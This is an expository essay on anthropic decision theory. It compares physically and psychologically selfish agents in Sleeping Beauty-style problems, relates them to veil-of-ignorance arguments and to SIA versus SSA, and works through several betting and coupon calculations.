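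Armstrong's paper on anthropic decision theory calls the first person physically selfish and the second psychologically selfish. He took the names from theories of personal identity but uses them only as labels for two sets of preferences. A physically selfish agent gives no value to worlds where only a copy of it exists. A psychologically selfish agent values the copy that exists in its place, but not the copy that exists beside it in the tails world.

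His table covers Sleeping Beauty and an identical agent labelled Snow White. It shows how much Beauty values each outcome if everyone buys at price *x*. The last two rows give the expected values and the prices derived from them.

| World | Prior probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
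| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | ½ − *x* | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The psychologically selfish column matches the average utilitarian's in every row. The physically selfish column matches half of the total utilitarian's only in expectation. After heads, Beauty is equally likely to lose the full *x* or nothing, so her average loss is half of *x*.

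The same distinction resolves an argument Armstrong made in the discussion of Beluga's post. He defended the price of 50p by treating a selfish agent as half total utilitarian and half hater of her copy. He reasoned that the hater would pay nothing for the coupon, so the mixed agent should pay less than the total utilitarian.

Whether it does depends on how the hater feels about a heads world in which she does not exist. If she is pleased that the other person loses *x* there, this cancels the loss of *x* that she suffers when she is the one who exists, so she expects zero at any price. Mixing her preference with the total utilitarian's then halves the stakes but leaves the price at two thirds of a pound. If she instead counts the lone person's loss as her own, whoever that person is, she expects −*x*/2, and an agent with the mixed preference pays up to 50p. Armstrong's hater already had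 psychologically selfish preferences about the heads world.

### Ordinary selfishness is only a partial description

Armstrong concluded that it is pointless to ask which of these agents is really selfish. A selfish person normally means something like "I will have one continuous future, and I care about the person who lives it." This describes her preferences in worlds where she has a single timeline and no copies. It doesn't rank worlds in which a copy exists beside her or in her place, so many utility functions fit it, including both the physically and the psychologically selfish ones. Those two agree on every everyday case but rank some of the other worlds differently. Armstrong compares "selfish" to "featherless biped", a partial definition that people mistake for a complete one.

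One theory of personal identity holds that a person survives as a single future copy, but that if there are two, neither is that person. Armstrong finds this view slightly ridiculous but says it still gives clear preferences. Someone who held it before being copied would value nothing in the tails world, so she would not want her successors to pay anything for the coupon. One could also call both people in the tails world "me". lackofcheese noted that one must then choose whether to add or average over one's selves. The coupon is worth two thirds of a pound if one adds and 50p if one averages.

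An agent may also care partly about a world in which only its copy exists. Let *c* be the weight it gives to such a world, so *c* is 0 for a physically selfish agent and 1 for a psychologically selfish one. The expected value of buying is ½ − ¼(3 + *c*)*x*, and the highest price the agent will pay is 2/(3 + *c*). As *c* increases from 0 to 1, this price falls smoothly from two thirds of a pound to a half.

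One reader accepted most of this but objected that two extensions can fit the familiar cases without being equally good. Two people may agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds but disagree about whether penguins are, and one answer may still be better. Similarly, one function may be a more natural extension of ordinary selfishness than the other, and there are arguments for each.

### The case for indifference

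Jack's indifference to a world without him follows from the plain meaning of selfishness, since the coupon cannot make him richer or poorer if he never exists. The preference about boxes seems to support this reading even more strongly. An agent that wants "boxes that I made" gives no value to its copy's box in W2, because it did not make that box, just as it did not make the copy's box in W1.

The zero may look like a claim about how well off Jack is when he does not exist, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a level of well-being in that case. Neil Feit has argued that everyone does and that the level is zero. In *Well-Being without Being?*, Carlson and Johansson (2017) raise the problem of the missing subject against him, asking how someone can have a level of well-being in a scenario that does not contain her.

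Jack does not need to settle whether existing can be better or worse for him than not existing. In the heads world without him, he is absent whether or not Roger buys the coupon. On Feit's view, his well-being there is zero either way, so the purchase changes nothing for him. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes the opposing view, non-comparativism, according to which one state of affairs can be better or worse for a person than another only if the person exists in both. Jack exists in neither outcome, so neither is better for him. lackofcheese made a similar point with algebra. Any constant can replace zero in the worlds without Jack, because it appears in the expected value of both buying and declining and cancels out. The constant matters only if his choice affects whether he exists.

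For the same reason, the coupon does not depend on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing. Many philosophers have argued that it cannot be, on the ground that merely possible people have no being. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, object that this reasoning would also imply that no world is better than any other for anybody.

### The case for valuing a replacement

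Armstrong argues for the other side with an example about a friend. If someone told you that the person you know is a perfect copy of your friend and that the original never existed, you would probably treat the person no differently. If the distinction seems not to matter for a friend, it may not matter for you either. The two heads worlds in Armstrong's table also match in every quality, including the lone inhabitant's memories, and differ only in which of two identical people that inhabitant is. Some philosophers doubt that these are two separate possibilities. If they are not, the physically selfish agent cannot tell which world to ignore.

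Derek Parfit's work on survival offers some support. McMahan, in *It Might Have Been!*, summarises Parfit's main example, in which surgeons transplant the two halves of a person's brain into different bodies. The resulting people cannot both be the original, yet each seems to preserve much of what the original had reason to care about. Parfit inferred that what matters is psychological continuity, not identity. He also allowed that two mental states can be connected by being alike, even if neither helped to cause the other. On that view, an exact copy might have everything that matters to Jack without inheriting anything from him.

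This step is open to challenge. McMahan himself holds that the connections that matter must run through the physical continuity of the brain, and no such continuity links Jack to a Roger who exists instead of him. McMahan also distinguishes identity over time from identity across possible worlds, which concerns whether a particular person would have existed if events had gone differently. Parfit's example is about identity over time, but the coupon is about identity across possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes two main families of theories about survival: psychological-continuity views, on which you are the future being who inherits your mental features, and brute-physical views, on which you are the being that has your body or is the same organism. Neither family gives Jack a reason to regard Roger as himself, because Roger neither inherits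 Jack's mind nor has his body.

A second difficulty is that a view based on similarity seems to recommend caring about one's copy in the tails world too, since that copy is just as similar, but the psychologically selfish agent ignores it. In the discussion with Armstrong, lackofcheese asked why anyone would value people like themselves only when they themselves do not exist, and what such an agent would do if two people resembled it equally.

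Armstrong's answer draws on Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory. Nozick held that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does, so whether someone is you can depend on who else exists. Armstrong extends this from later times to other worlds with the rule "If I don't exist, I value the person that most closely resembles me." In the tails world, the closest person to Jack is Jack himself, so he doesn't value Roger. In the heads world, Jack doesn't exist and Roger is the closest person to him, so Jack values Roger. This explains why Jack's concern shifts between worlds, and Armstrong adds that the rule needs no further justification because it describes what an agent values. But under Nozick's theory, nobody is the continuer when two candidates tie, so an agent with this preference still needs a rule for worlds that contain two copies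 of it but not the agent itself.

Beluga, playing devil's advocate, argued for 50p without assuming that anyone values a replacement. An egoist in cell B might refuse to identify himself with whoever would have been in that cell if the coin had landed the other way. He would still pay in "counterfactual mugging", a problem in which someone asks you for money after a coin toss and would have rewarded you after the opposite result if you were the type to pay. He would pay because the person who pays and the person who would have been rewarded share a past self, who could have approved the bargain. The incubator's creatures have no past, and only the cell connects one in the heads world to one in the tails world. The egoist therefore considers what he himself gets in whichever world turns out to be real. He gets −*x* after heads and 1 − *x* after tails, so he pays up to 50p.

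I-statements of this kind appeal to an agent already in its room. If the coin landed heads, the person now holding the coupon is the person who exists, and he no longer has to consider the possibility of Jack's absence. lackofcheese replied that the egoist must still decide how much weight to give each of the selves he might be, and that averaging over them leads him to change his price when he learns his cell number. This is a drawback of the egoist's position, but it does not make the position incoherent as a set of values about worlds.

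Indifference seems the more natural reading of the preference Armstrong began with, because "made" ties that preference to the box the agent actually produces. Someone who cared about having a successor of the right type, whichever individual it was, would have more reason to value a replacement.

### Boxes and crosses again

A physically selfish A exists in W2 for certain and in W1 with probability 1/2. If all agents make crosses, A expects

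½ × (½ × 2 + ½ × 0) + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

If they all make boxes, A expects ½ × (½ × 5 + ½ × 0) + ½ × 0 = 1.25, compared with 1.5 for crosses. B's figures are the same, so both agents make crosses. These values are half of the 3 and 2.5 that an additive agent gets by counting every shape at full value. The correct non-indexical replacement for a physically selfish agent therefore halves the value of shapes in both worlds and ranks the options as the additive agent does.

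If A is psychologically selfish, it also counts B's shape when W1 contains only B. It expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2 from crosses and ½ × 5 = 2.5 from boxes, so it makes boxes. Armstrong got the same figures in 2011 by halving values only in W2. His fourth model therefore described a psychologically selfish agent, although he introduced the distinction later.

An agent that partly cares about its replacement can make either shape, depending on the weight *c* from before. Crosses are worth 1.5 + 0.5*c* and boxes 1.25 + 1.25*c*, so the agent switches from crosses to boxes when *c* passes 1/3. Even an agent that is fairly selfish in the physical sense might therefore make boxes, if it took some comfort in being replaced by an exact copy.

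The result for physically selfish agents holds for any number of copies. Suppose there are *N* agents who might exist, and that each is equally likely to be among the *n*(*w*) copies in world *w*. Then A exists in *w* with probability *n*(*w*)/*N*, and its expected value for policy *d* is the sum over all worlds of

P(*w*) × (*n*(*w*)/*N*) × *u*(*w*, *d*).

This is the additive agent's sum divided by *N*, the number of agents who might exist, which is the same in every world. The comment on *Three easy anthropic models and two hard ones* was that the fourth model is just the first divided by the number of agents. That is right if the number is *N*. The psychological reading divides by *n*(*w*) instead, which varies from world to world and can reverse the ranking.

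### When the agent also values something else

Halving the value of shapes in both worlds can still change what the agent makes if it has a second aim. Armstrong noted that in a mixture of preferences, a total utilitarian component favors the higher coupon price twice as strongly as a physically selfish one does.

The effect appears in the boxes-and-crosses problem if we add a small non-indexical preference. The figures below are this report's own, not Armstrong's. Suppose the agent also values the existence of boxes in the world at 0.4, whoever makes them and however many there are. If everyone makes boxes, each world contains at least one box, so the policy of making boxes gains 0.4.

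| What the agent values besides the bonus | Crosses | Boxes without the bonus | Boxes with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shape at full value | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Its own shape, physically selfish | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| Its own shape, psychologically selfish | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The additive agent still makes crosses, by 3 to 2.9, but the physically selfish agent now makes boxes, by 1.65 to 1.5. Without the bonus, both agents ranked the policies in the same order, but crosses led by 0.5 for the additive agent and by only 0.25 for the physically selfish one. Any bonus between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore leads them to make different shapes. An observer who had seen both agents make crosses, and had modelled the selfish one as if it valued every shape fully, would wrongly predict that it would still make crosses once the second preference applied.

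The gap widens with the number of agents who might have existed. If the machine draws its agents from a pool of 100, a physically selfish agent prefers crosses by only 0.5/100 = 0.005, so a very slight liking for boxes in general outweighs its interest in its own output. The liking for boxes counts in every world, while the interest in its own shapes counts only in the few where the agent exists. If the agent cared about boxes in general only in worlds that contained it, both preferences would shrink together as the pool grew, and it would make boxes whenever the bonus was above 1/3, whatever the size of the pool.

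## The same choice behind a veil of ignorance

Economists and moral philosophers had studied a similar choice long before Armstrong's problem. They imagined a self-interested person who must choose between societies without knowing whose place they will occupy. Because this person could turn out to be anybody, they rank the societies by everyone's welfare, even though they care only about their own. William Vickrey proposed the idea in 1945, and John Harsanyi arrived at it independently in 1953. John Rawls gave it its usual name, the veil of ignorance, in 1971.

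Whether the chooser ranks societies by total or average welfare depends largely on whether the chooser is sure to exist. Physically and psychologically selfish agents disagree on the related question of how to evaluate a world that contains only their copy.

### Harsanyi's equal-chance model

Harsanyi sketched the argument in a few lines, as Mongin and Pivato note in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018). He relied on the theory of risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had recently developed, in which a rational person values an uncertain prospect at its expected utility.

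Suppose a society has *n* members with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. The chooser knows these figures but not whose life they will lead, so they give each life the same probability, 1/*n*. The expected utility of joining the society is then

(1/*n*) × *u*₁ + (1/*n*) × *u*₂ + … + (1/*n*) × *u*ₙ = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*,

which is the society's average utility. Harsanyi repeated the point in 1955, in a passage that *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes. The average, he wrote, gives the value of a person's prospects under "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual".

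The chooser maximises the average because it equals their own expected utility, and never starts to care about other people. Armstrong's agent can likewise count every shape at a reduced value without wanting its copy to have any.

Rawls rejected Harsanyi's view that someone in complete ignorance should treat every outcome as equally likely (*Original position arguments*). He thought the chooser was too ignorant to assign any probabilities and should look only at the worst position in each society. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, objects that an ordinary gambler who followed Rawls's rule would never accept a small chance of a small loss for a large chance of a large gain. Armstrong's agent has less reason for such caution, because it knows the odds of the two worlds. Its chances of being one copy or the other within W2 don't matter, since both make the same shape.

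Harsanyi's model also requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and the chooser's view of what it is like to be Ann may not match Ann's own. Thomas notes that Vickrey began a later discussion with the "heroic assumption" that everyone has similar preferences. This assumption is nearly true of copies by definition, because their preferences differ only in what "itself" refers to.

### A chooser who might never exist

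Ranking societies by total utility and by average utility gives the same result if they all have the same number of members, but the rankings can differ if the number varies. Suppose one world contains only Ann, who has a utility of 10, and another contains Ann and Bob, who have 6 each. A chooser who is sure to exist gets 10 in the first world and 6 in the second, so they choose the first, which has the higher average.

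Rawls was not a utilitarian, but he agreed that the veil favours average over total utility, because his chooser knows that they exist but not who they are. Gregory Kavka, in *Rawls on average and total utility* (1975), saw this as "a (possibly justifiable) bias in favor of those already existing". In Thomas's reconstruction of the argument, Kavka gives the chooser an equal chance of being anyone who exists in at least one of the worlds being compared, and counts non-existence as zero.

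The chooser is now equally likely to be Ann or Bob, and Bob does not exist in the first world. That world is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 to the chooser, while the second world, where both exist, is worth 6. The chooser therefore picks the second world, which also has the higher total, 12 rather than 10.

To see why this always happens, let *N* be the number of people who exist in at least one of the worlds. Let *n*(*w*) be the number who exist in world *w*, T(*w*) their total utility, and *z* the value of not existing. The chooser's expected utility is

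(T(*w*) + (*N* − *n*(*w*)) × *z*)/*N*.

When *z* is zero, this is T(*w*)/*N*. Since *N* is the same for every option, the chooser ranks the worlds by total utility. A physically selfish agent also divides by *N*, so it ranks policies as an additive agent does.

A different value of *z* can change the ranking. If not existing is worth 3, Ann's world is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5, which is more than the other world's 6. The two worlds are equally good when *z* is 2. Each person adds to a world's value only the amount by which their utility exceeds *z*, which philosophers call critical-level utilitarianism.

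Harsanyi could also have reached that view through his 1955 aggregation theorem, which involves no ignorant chooser. Thomas's version assumes that individual and overall value both follow expected utility theory. It also assumes that a change is an improvement if it is better for some people and worse for none, and that it does not matter who occupies which position. For a fixed population, overall value must then follow average utility. Assigning a utility to non-existence extends the theorem to populations of different sizes and leads to critical-level utilitarianism. Harsanyi was unwilling to assign one and insisted on the average, partly because he found the implications of total utilitarianism unattractive.

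### Supposing that one might never exist

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that we cannot use the veil of ignorance to decide how many people there should be. If choosers assume that they will certainly exist, they are not impartial, because the principle they choose affects who exists. Parfit compared this to choosing a principle that disadvantages women while assuming that one will be a man. But he also thought that choosers cannot assume they might never exist. We can imagine a different history in which we never existed, but we cannot suppose that we might never have existed in the actual one.

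Parfit used two imagined hells to show what goes wrong if the chooser is sure to exist. In Hell One, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In Hell Two, ten million innocent people suffer the same agony for fifty years minus a day. A self-interested chooser who is sure to exist prefers Hell Two because it is a day shorter. Parfit found this unacceptable, because Hell Two contains almost a million times as much suffering. Kavka's chooser avoids this mistake. If the ten people in Hell One are among the ten million in Hell Two, the chooser has a one in a million chance of suffering in Hell One and is certain to suffer in Hell Two.

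*Against the Repugnant Conclusion* (2023), which uses the veil to defend average utility, argues that the method cannot work if the chooser must also consider the infinite set of possible people who will never exist. This objection is weaker against Kavka's version, which includes only people who exist under at least one option. Adding any finite number of others would not change the ranking, because they would not exist under any option.

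Armstrong mentions Rawls in a footnote on physical selfishness and doubts that the veil can extend to ignorance of one's own existence. Kavka had anticipated this worry. He suggested that the chooser could act for a client whose identity is unknown and who might not exist, much as we make choices for the sake of descendants who may never be born.

Beluga's gnomes, which advise any human who appears in their cell, serve the same purpose. A gnome can sensibly wonder whether its client will exist, even if the client cannot, and this answers Parfit's point about what a person can suppose. It does not settle what a gnome should count when its own cell is empty, which Beluga and Armstrong disputed.

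Thomas's version has no chooser. He asks whether an equal chance of each life in one world would be better for an individual than an equal chance of each life in another, where one of the "lives" may be non-existence. He therefore doesn't have to settle what anyone can imagine, but he needs a view about how good a chance of non-existence is for somebody.

### Why an equal chance of each life?

It also requires a reason to think that we can use this comparison to judge which world is better overall. Thomas derives this link from three principles. We can follow the derivation with Ann and Bob, starting from a world where Ann exists with a utility of 10 and Bob does not exist.

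1. It does not matter who occupies which position. The world is therefore just as good as a coin toss that creates either Ann or Bob, with a utility of 10.
2. If each person faces the same prospect under two options, the options are equally good. So the coin toss is just as good as one that creates both people, with 10 each, or neither. Under both tosses, each person has an even chance of existing.
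3. If everybody is always in the same position as everybody else, one option is better overall exactly when it is better for each person. The second toss is therefore as good as an even chance of a life at 10 is for one individual.

The first two steps are controversial even when everyone is sure to exist. The economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin for the better life is fairer than deciding in advance who gets it. Thomas replies that if the toss were an improvement, then tossing the coin and leaving both people slightly worse off would still be no worse than deciding in advance, even though it would be certain to produce a worse distribution of welfare.

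Armstrong's two kinds of selfish agent also differ on the second step. A physically selfish Ann is indifferent between the two coin tosses, because she has an even chance of existing in both. A psychologically selfish Ann values whoever exists in her place, so the first toss is worth 10 to her, but the second is worth only 5 because half the time it creates nobody. She would therefore reject the second step, which a physically selfish person has good reason to accept.

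### What a chance of existing is worth

Thomas tests views about non-existence with an example about an embryo. Someone can either incubate it, giving a child called Jill a happy life with a utility of 10, or toss a coin to decide whether to incubate it. If non-existence counts as zero, the coin toss has an expected utility of only 5 for Jill. Incubating the embryo for certain would therefore be better for her, even if it reduced her utility to 6.

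Thomas and many others instead have the intuition that the coin toss is exactly as good for Jill as certain incubation, and better than certain incubation at 6. This is supported by a view he calls conditionalism, which holds that a prospect is as good for a person as it would be given that the person exists. He finds conditionalism the most intuitive answer, but combining it with the veil leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which he regards as problematic. This form of average utilitarianism gives Ann's world a value of 10 and the shared world a value of 6, as Harsanyi's model does, and it also ranks Hell Two higher.

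In the boxes-and-crosses problem, however, conditionalism leads to crosses. The table gives the value of each option to a chooser who is equally likely to be either of two people, or either of two agents.

| How the chooser treats their own absence | Ann alone | Ann and Bob | All crosses | All boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes they exist in whichever world is real | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Counts it as zero | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
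| Considers only the cases where they exist | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1.67 |

Under conditionalism, the chance that a given agent exists in W1 is 1/4, and the chance that it exists in W2 is 1/2. W1 therefore accounts for a third of the cases in which the agent exists, and boxes are worth ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 0 = 1.67. The commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post reached the same figure by averaging over all the agents.

Conditionalism in effect divides the expected total by the expected number of agents. If the agents' choice does not affect how many of them exist, that number is the same for every policy, so conditionalism ranks policies as the expected total does.

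The value of non-existence, *z*, cancels out of the boxes-and-crosses problem, as it did for the coupon. In Ann and Bob's case, *z* decides the answer, because the choice determines whether Bob exists. Armstrong's agent need only decide whether it counts as existing in a W1 that contains only its copy.

### A copy is not pretending

The veil is a respected precedent for replacing self-interest with an impersonal sum or average, but its purpose is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls wanted principles for judging whether constitutions and economic and social arrangements are just. Real citizens know who they are, but Rawls thinks justice requires them to reason as if they did not.

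A rich citizen can therefore ask why it matters what they would have chosen in ignorance. Thomas similarly objects that Vickrey's argument does not show that we have any reason to maximise average utility, even if a chooser behind the veil would do so. Defenders of the veil need a moral premise to answer this, but a copy in one of Armstrong's rooms needs none, because it really cannot tell which agent it is and has to act anyway. It can use the aggregate for purely selfish reasons, and doing so does not make it fair-minded.

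The copy also has no reason to accept arguments that depend on impartiality. Parfit objected that a chooser who is sure to exist ignores the interests of people who might never be born, but a selfish agent can admit this without changing its ranking. He also argued that nobody can suppose they might never actually exist. This applies to a copy that is already in its room, but less clearly to an agent that judges policies from before the coin toss, since the world without it is then one of the possible histories that Parfit agreed we can imagine.

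## How beliefs about one's location can do the work of the weights

The veil and the halving trick both evaluate a policy from outside, using prior probabilities and a value for every copy's output. An agent can instead keep valuing only the shape it makes itself and update its probability for each world on the fact that it finds itself in a room.

Under SIA, the agent gives W1 a probability of 1/3 and W2 a probability of 2/3. Its own cross is worth 2 in either world. Its own box is worth ⅓ × 5 + ⅔ × 0 = 5/3, so it makes a cross. Under SSA, both worlds keep a probability of 1/2, so its own box is worth 2.5 and it makes a box. Under SIA, then, the agent makes the same choice as the additive agent, and under SSA it makes the same choice as the agent with halved values, although it gives no value to its copy's shape.

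### Why the rankings match

The match holds for any number of worlds and copies. Let E be the expected number of copies, which is the sum of P(*w*) × *n*(*w*) over all worlds. Under SIA, the probability of world *w* is P(*w*) × *n*(*w*)/E, so the agent's expected value for its own output under policy *d* is the sum of

(P(*w*) × *n*(*w*)/E) × *u*(*w*, *d*).

This is the additive agent's score divided by E. If the agent's choice does not affect the number of copies, E is the same for every policy and the two rankings agree. In the boxes-and-crosses problem, E is 1.5, so the additive agent's scores of 3 and 2.5 become 2 and 5/3.

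Under SSA, if every world contains at least one copy, the probability of *w* is P(*w*). The agent's expected value is then the sum of P(*w*) × *u*(*w*, *d*). An agent that divides the value of each object by the number of copies in its world has the same score.

Other beliefs have matching weights too. Suppose the agent gives world *w* a probability *c*(*w*), however it arrived at it. An observer who uses the prior probabilities can reproduce its choices by counting every copy's output at a weight of

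*c*(*w*)/(P(*w*) × *n*(*w*)).

The weight is the same in every world under SIA, and it is 1/*n*(*w*) under SSA. An agent that values only its own shape makes a cross if it gives W2 a probability above 3/5. At exactly 3/5, the formula counts a shape in W2 three quarters as much as one in W1. An impersonal agent switches between boxes and crosses at the same discount.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) offers a way to distinguish the two rules. How strongly a world predicts what I observe depends on how likely I was to exist in it, and how likely I was to observe this if I did exist. In the incubator everyone observes the same room, so only my chance of existing matters. I should follow SSA if I was bound to exist in any world that could contain me, and SIA if I was more likely to exist in a world with more people.

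The physically and psychologically selfish agents differ on almost the same point. Agent A exists in W1 with probability 1/2 and in W2 for certain, so if it conditions on its own existence, it gives W1 a probability of 1/3, as SIA does. A psychologically selfish agent values whoever exists in its place, so for its purposes it is certain to exist in either world. This makes it hard to tell whether the dispute over the coupon was about values or beliefs.

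### How much one copy controls

Armstrong named two assumptions an agent can make about its copies. Under "individual impact", it treats their choices as unconnected to its own. Under "total impact", it treats its decision as controlling all of their choices. An agent that values only its own shape can ignore the difference, because it places no value on its copy's shape, but the difference matters to an agent that values everyone's total winnings. The table gives the highest price, in pounds, that this second agent will pay for the incubator's coupon.

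| Beliefs | Individual impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 2/3 | 4/5 |

With SSA and total impact, the buyer makes the same calculation as the total utilitarian earlier, and so pays up to two thirds of a pound. With SIA and individual impact, the buyer expects ⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × (1 − *x*), which is positive up to the same price. The two people in the tails world enter the first calculation through the sum of the gains, and the second through the probability of tails.

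Armstrong's version of the result is that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. We therefore can't infer an agent's beliefs or her decision theory from her actions alone. If Beauty buys at 60p and refuses at 70p, she may be a thirder who counts only what she causes, or a halfer who adds up both copies' winnings and assumes that they will choose alike. She may instead be physically selfish and have worked out the best policy from the prior probabilities.

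A bet on the coin cannot separate Beauty's beliefs from her values and from what she thinks she controls. Other choices could narrow down the explanation. For example, if she gives up £1 so that her copy receives £2, she probably isn't selfish towards her copies.

Armstrong concludes that it may be pointless to ask which probabilities are correct. The usual arguments for having probabilities show that an agent without consistent probabilities will lose out, but here two agents with different probabilities can make all the same bets. He also distrusts our intuitions about who we should expect to be, because they evolved in a world where nobody was duplicated or merged. In one discussion he asked whether one of two identical copies that are about to merge has a 50% chance of dying. He also notes that SIA breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite, whereas his own method still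 works if utilities are bounded.

Armstrong applies the same reasoning to the presumptuous philosopher, who bets on the more populous universe at enormous odds. Suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who adds up everyone's winnings should bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, even if he thinks the two universes are equally likely, because a trillion trillion philosophers win if he is right and only one loses if he is wrong. A selfish philosopher, Armstrong says, should bet at even odds.

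That is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. Under Armstrong's own classification, a physically selfish one bets like a total utilitarian, because he is far more likely to exist in the large universe. Selfishness therefore removes the paradox only if the philosopher also cares about whoever would have existed in his place.

Values can also imitate beliefs in the opposite direction. In the doomsday argument, SSA implies that humanity will probably die out soon, because we are more likely to be among the people who have lived so far if few others follow. Armstrong describes an average utilitarian who chooses between two coupons. One pays £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event happens. Suppose both events have a probability of 1/2, and that 200 billion people will ever live if humanity survives but only 100 billion if it doesn't. A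 pound adds twice as much to the average in the smaller population, and only the second coupon can pay out there, so it is worth 1.5 times as much to her as the first. She buys it and appears to fear extinction, although she gives survival a probability of 1/2.

### Counting the copies twice

The last price in the table, 4/5, is the one the submissive gnome advised for total utilitarians. An ordinary total utilitarian who pays it has counted the second person twice. SIA doubles the weight of the tails world because it contains two people, and total impact then doubles the gain there for the same reason. With *N* people after tails, the tails world has a weight of 1, *N* or *N*² relative to heads, depending on whether the calculation multiplies by *N* zero, one or two times.

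The mistake costs money. At a price of 75p, this person expects to gain about 8p (⅓ × (−0.75) + ⅔ × 2 × 0.25). But if everyone buys at 75p, the expected total is a loss of 12.5p (½ × (−0.75) + ½ × 0.50).

Conitzer gives an example that is almost identical to the boxes-and-crosses problem. Left pays 5 after heads, when Beauty wakes once, and Right pays 2 at each of the two wakings after tails. With Left as a box and Right as a cross, the only difference is that crosses are worthless in W1. The expected total is 2.5 for boxes and 2 for crosses, so an additive agent should make boxes. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory compares 5/3 for boxes with ⅔ × 2 × 2 = 8/3 for crosses, and so makes crosses.

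An agent that values only its own shape avoids the error because it doesn't count the copy's cross. It values its own cross at 4/3 and its own box at 5/3, so it chooses the box. An observer who models this agent as valuing every shape fully, instead of only its own, must also replace the agent's SIA beliefs with the prior probabilities. Otherwise, the observer will wrongly predict a cross.

The ten people who wanted to help a charity face the same difficulty. The puzzle comes from a writer called Psy-Kosh, who called it non-anthropic because nobody in it has copies or loses their memory. All ten people exist throughout, so a decider who raises the probability of tails to 90% is only applying Bayes' theorem. The difficulty arises when she credits her own answer with the whole donation, which nine linked deciders produce together.

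Several readers proposed dividing the donation among the deciders. Yes is then worth 0.9 × 1000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to each of them, and no is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so they all say no, which is the right answer. One reader objected that decision theory is about achieving one's goals, not dividing credit or blame, and that the division works only because it cancels a factor introduced by updating.

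The objection is fair, but a simpler explanation doesn't need the idea of credit. Each person has an even chance of being a decider, and cares about the charity whether or not she is one. A policy of saying yes is worth $910 when she is a decider. When she isn't, heads is 90% likely, so it is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1000 = $190. The average is $550, compared with $700 for saying no. A decider who switches to yes is ignoring the cases where she isn't a decider.

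A selfish version of the puzzle has no such conflict. Suppose each decider keeps the sum that would have gone to the charity, and the others get nothing. Once someone learns that she is a decider, yes is worth $910 to her and no is worth $700. Beforehand, when she has an even chance of being a decider, yes is worth $455 and no is worth $350. She prefers yes at both times, because learning that she is a decider rules out only cases in which she would get nothing.

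### The candy-bar objection

A commenter who discussed the theory with Armstrong argued that no single impersonal preference can represent an agent that wants as much candy as possible for itself, even if weights can always stand in for beliefs. He described two problems. In both, a fair coin is tossed, and one person is created after heads and two after tails. In the first problem, each person gives all three positions a probability of 1/3. In the second, each person gives the heads position 1/2 and each tails position 1/4. Anyone who wins a bet on tails gets one candy bar.

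To maximise their own expected candy, people should pay up to two thirds of a bar for the bet in the first problem and up to half a bar in the second. But someone maximising everyone's total expected candy should pay up to two thirds of a bar in both problems, and someone maximising the average should pay up to half a bar in both.

Armstrong replied that the problems were underspecified, because they gave the probability of being each person without the rule that produced it. He had assumed SSA, in which case the coin in the first problem must favour tails by two to one, and the averaging agent would pay two thirds of a bar after all. The commenter answered that he had specified a fair coin in both problems, and that he thought Armstrong was adjusting a free parameter after seeing the required answer.

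The two then looked for evidence that could change a person's self-locating probabilities without changing an outside observer's beliefs. The commenter had first suggested stopping some runs of the experiment, but admitted that an outsider would notice this. He then suggested varying how long Beauty stays awake. Armstrong answered that if she remembers how long she has been awake, this is ordinary evidence that his theory can use, and that if she forgets, the problem is just Sleeping Beauty with more wakings.

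The commenter is right about the weights. By the formula above, a candy bar in the tails world must count in full in the first problem and for half in the second, so no fixed weight works for both. But Armstrong has the stronger argument about the problems themselves, which are a single problem described once using SIA and once using SSA. Both have the same coin, people, evidence and payments, so a person who follows one rule will give the same probabilities in both.

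The objection therefore shows that an observer has to know the agent's rule before choosing the weights, but not that an agent with a settled rule lacks an impersonal equivalent. The resulting function depends on more than what the agent wants, since two equally selfish agents can need different functions because they disagree about the coin.

### The case for keeping probabilities

The commenter also gave a reason, unrelated to choice, for wanting probabilities. Beauty can wonder whether a newspaper outside her door will be Monday's, and her probability describes what she expects to see, which weights on outcomes do not.

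Others defend particular probabilities by pairing them with a decision theory. The philosopher R. Briggs argued in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers, because the opposite pairings are open to Dutch books. DiGiovanni sets out such a set of bets against an evidential thirder. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15 if the coin lands heads and loses $15 if it lands tails. At each waking, she can take a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Each bet pays a few extra cents to make it attractive.

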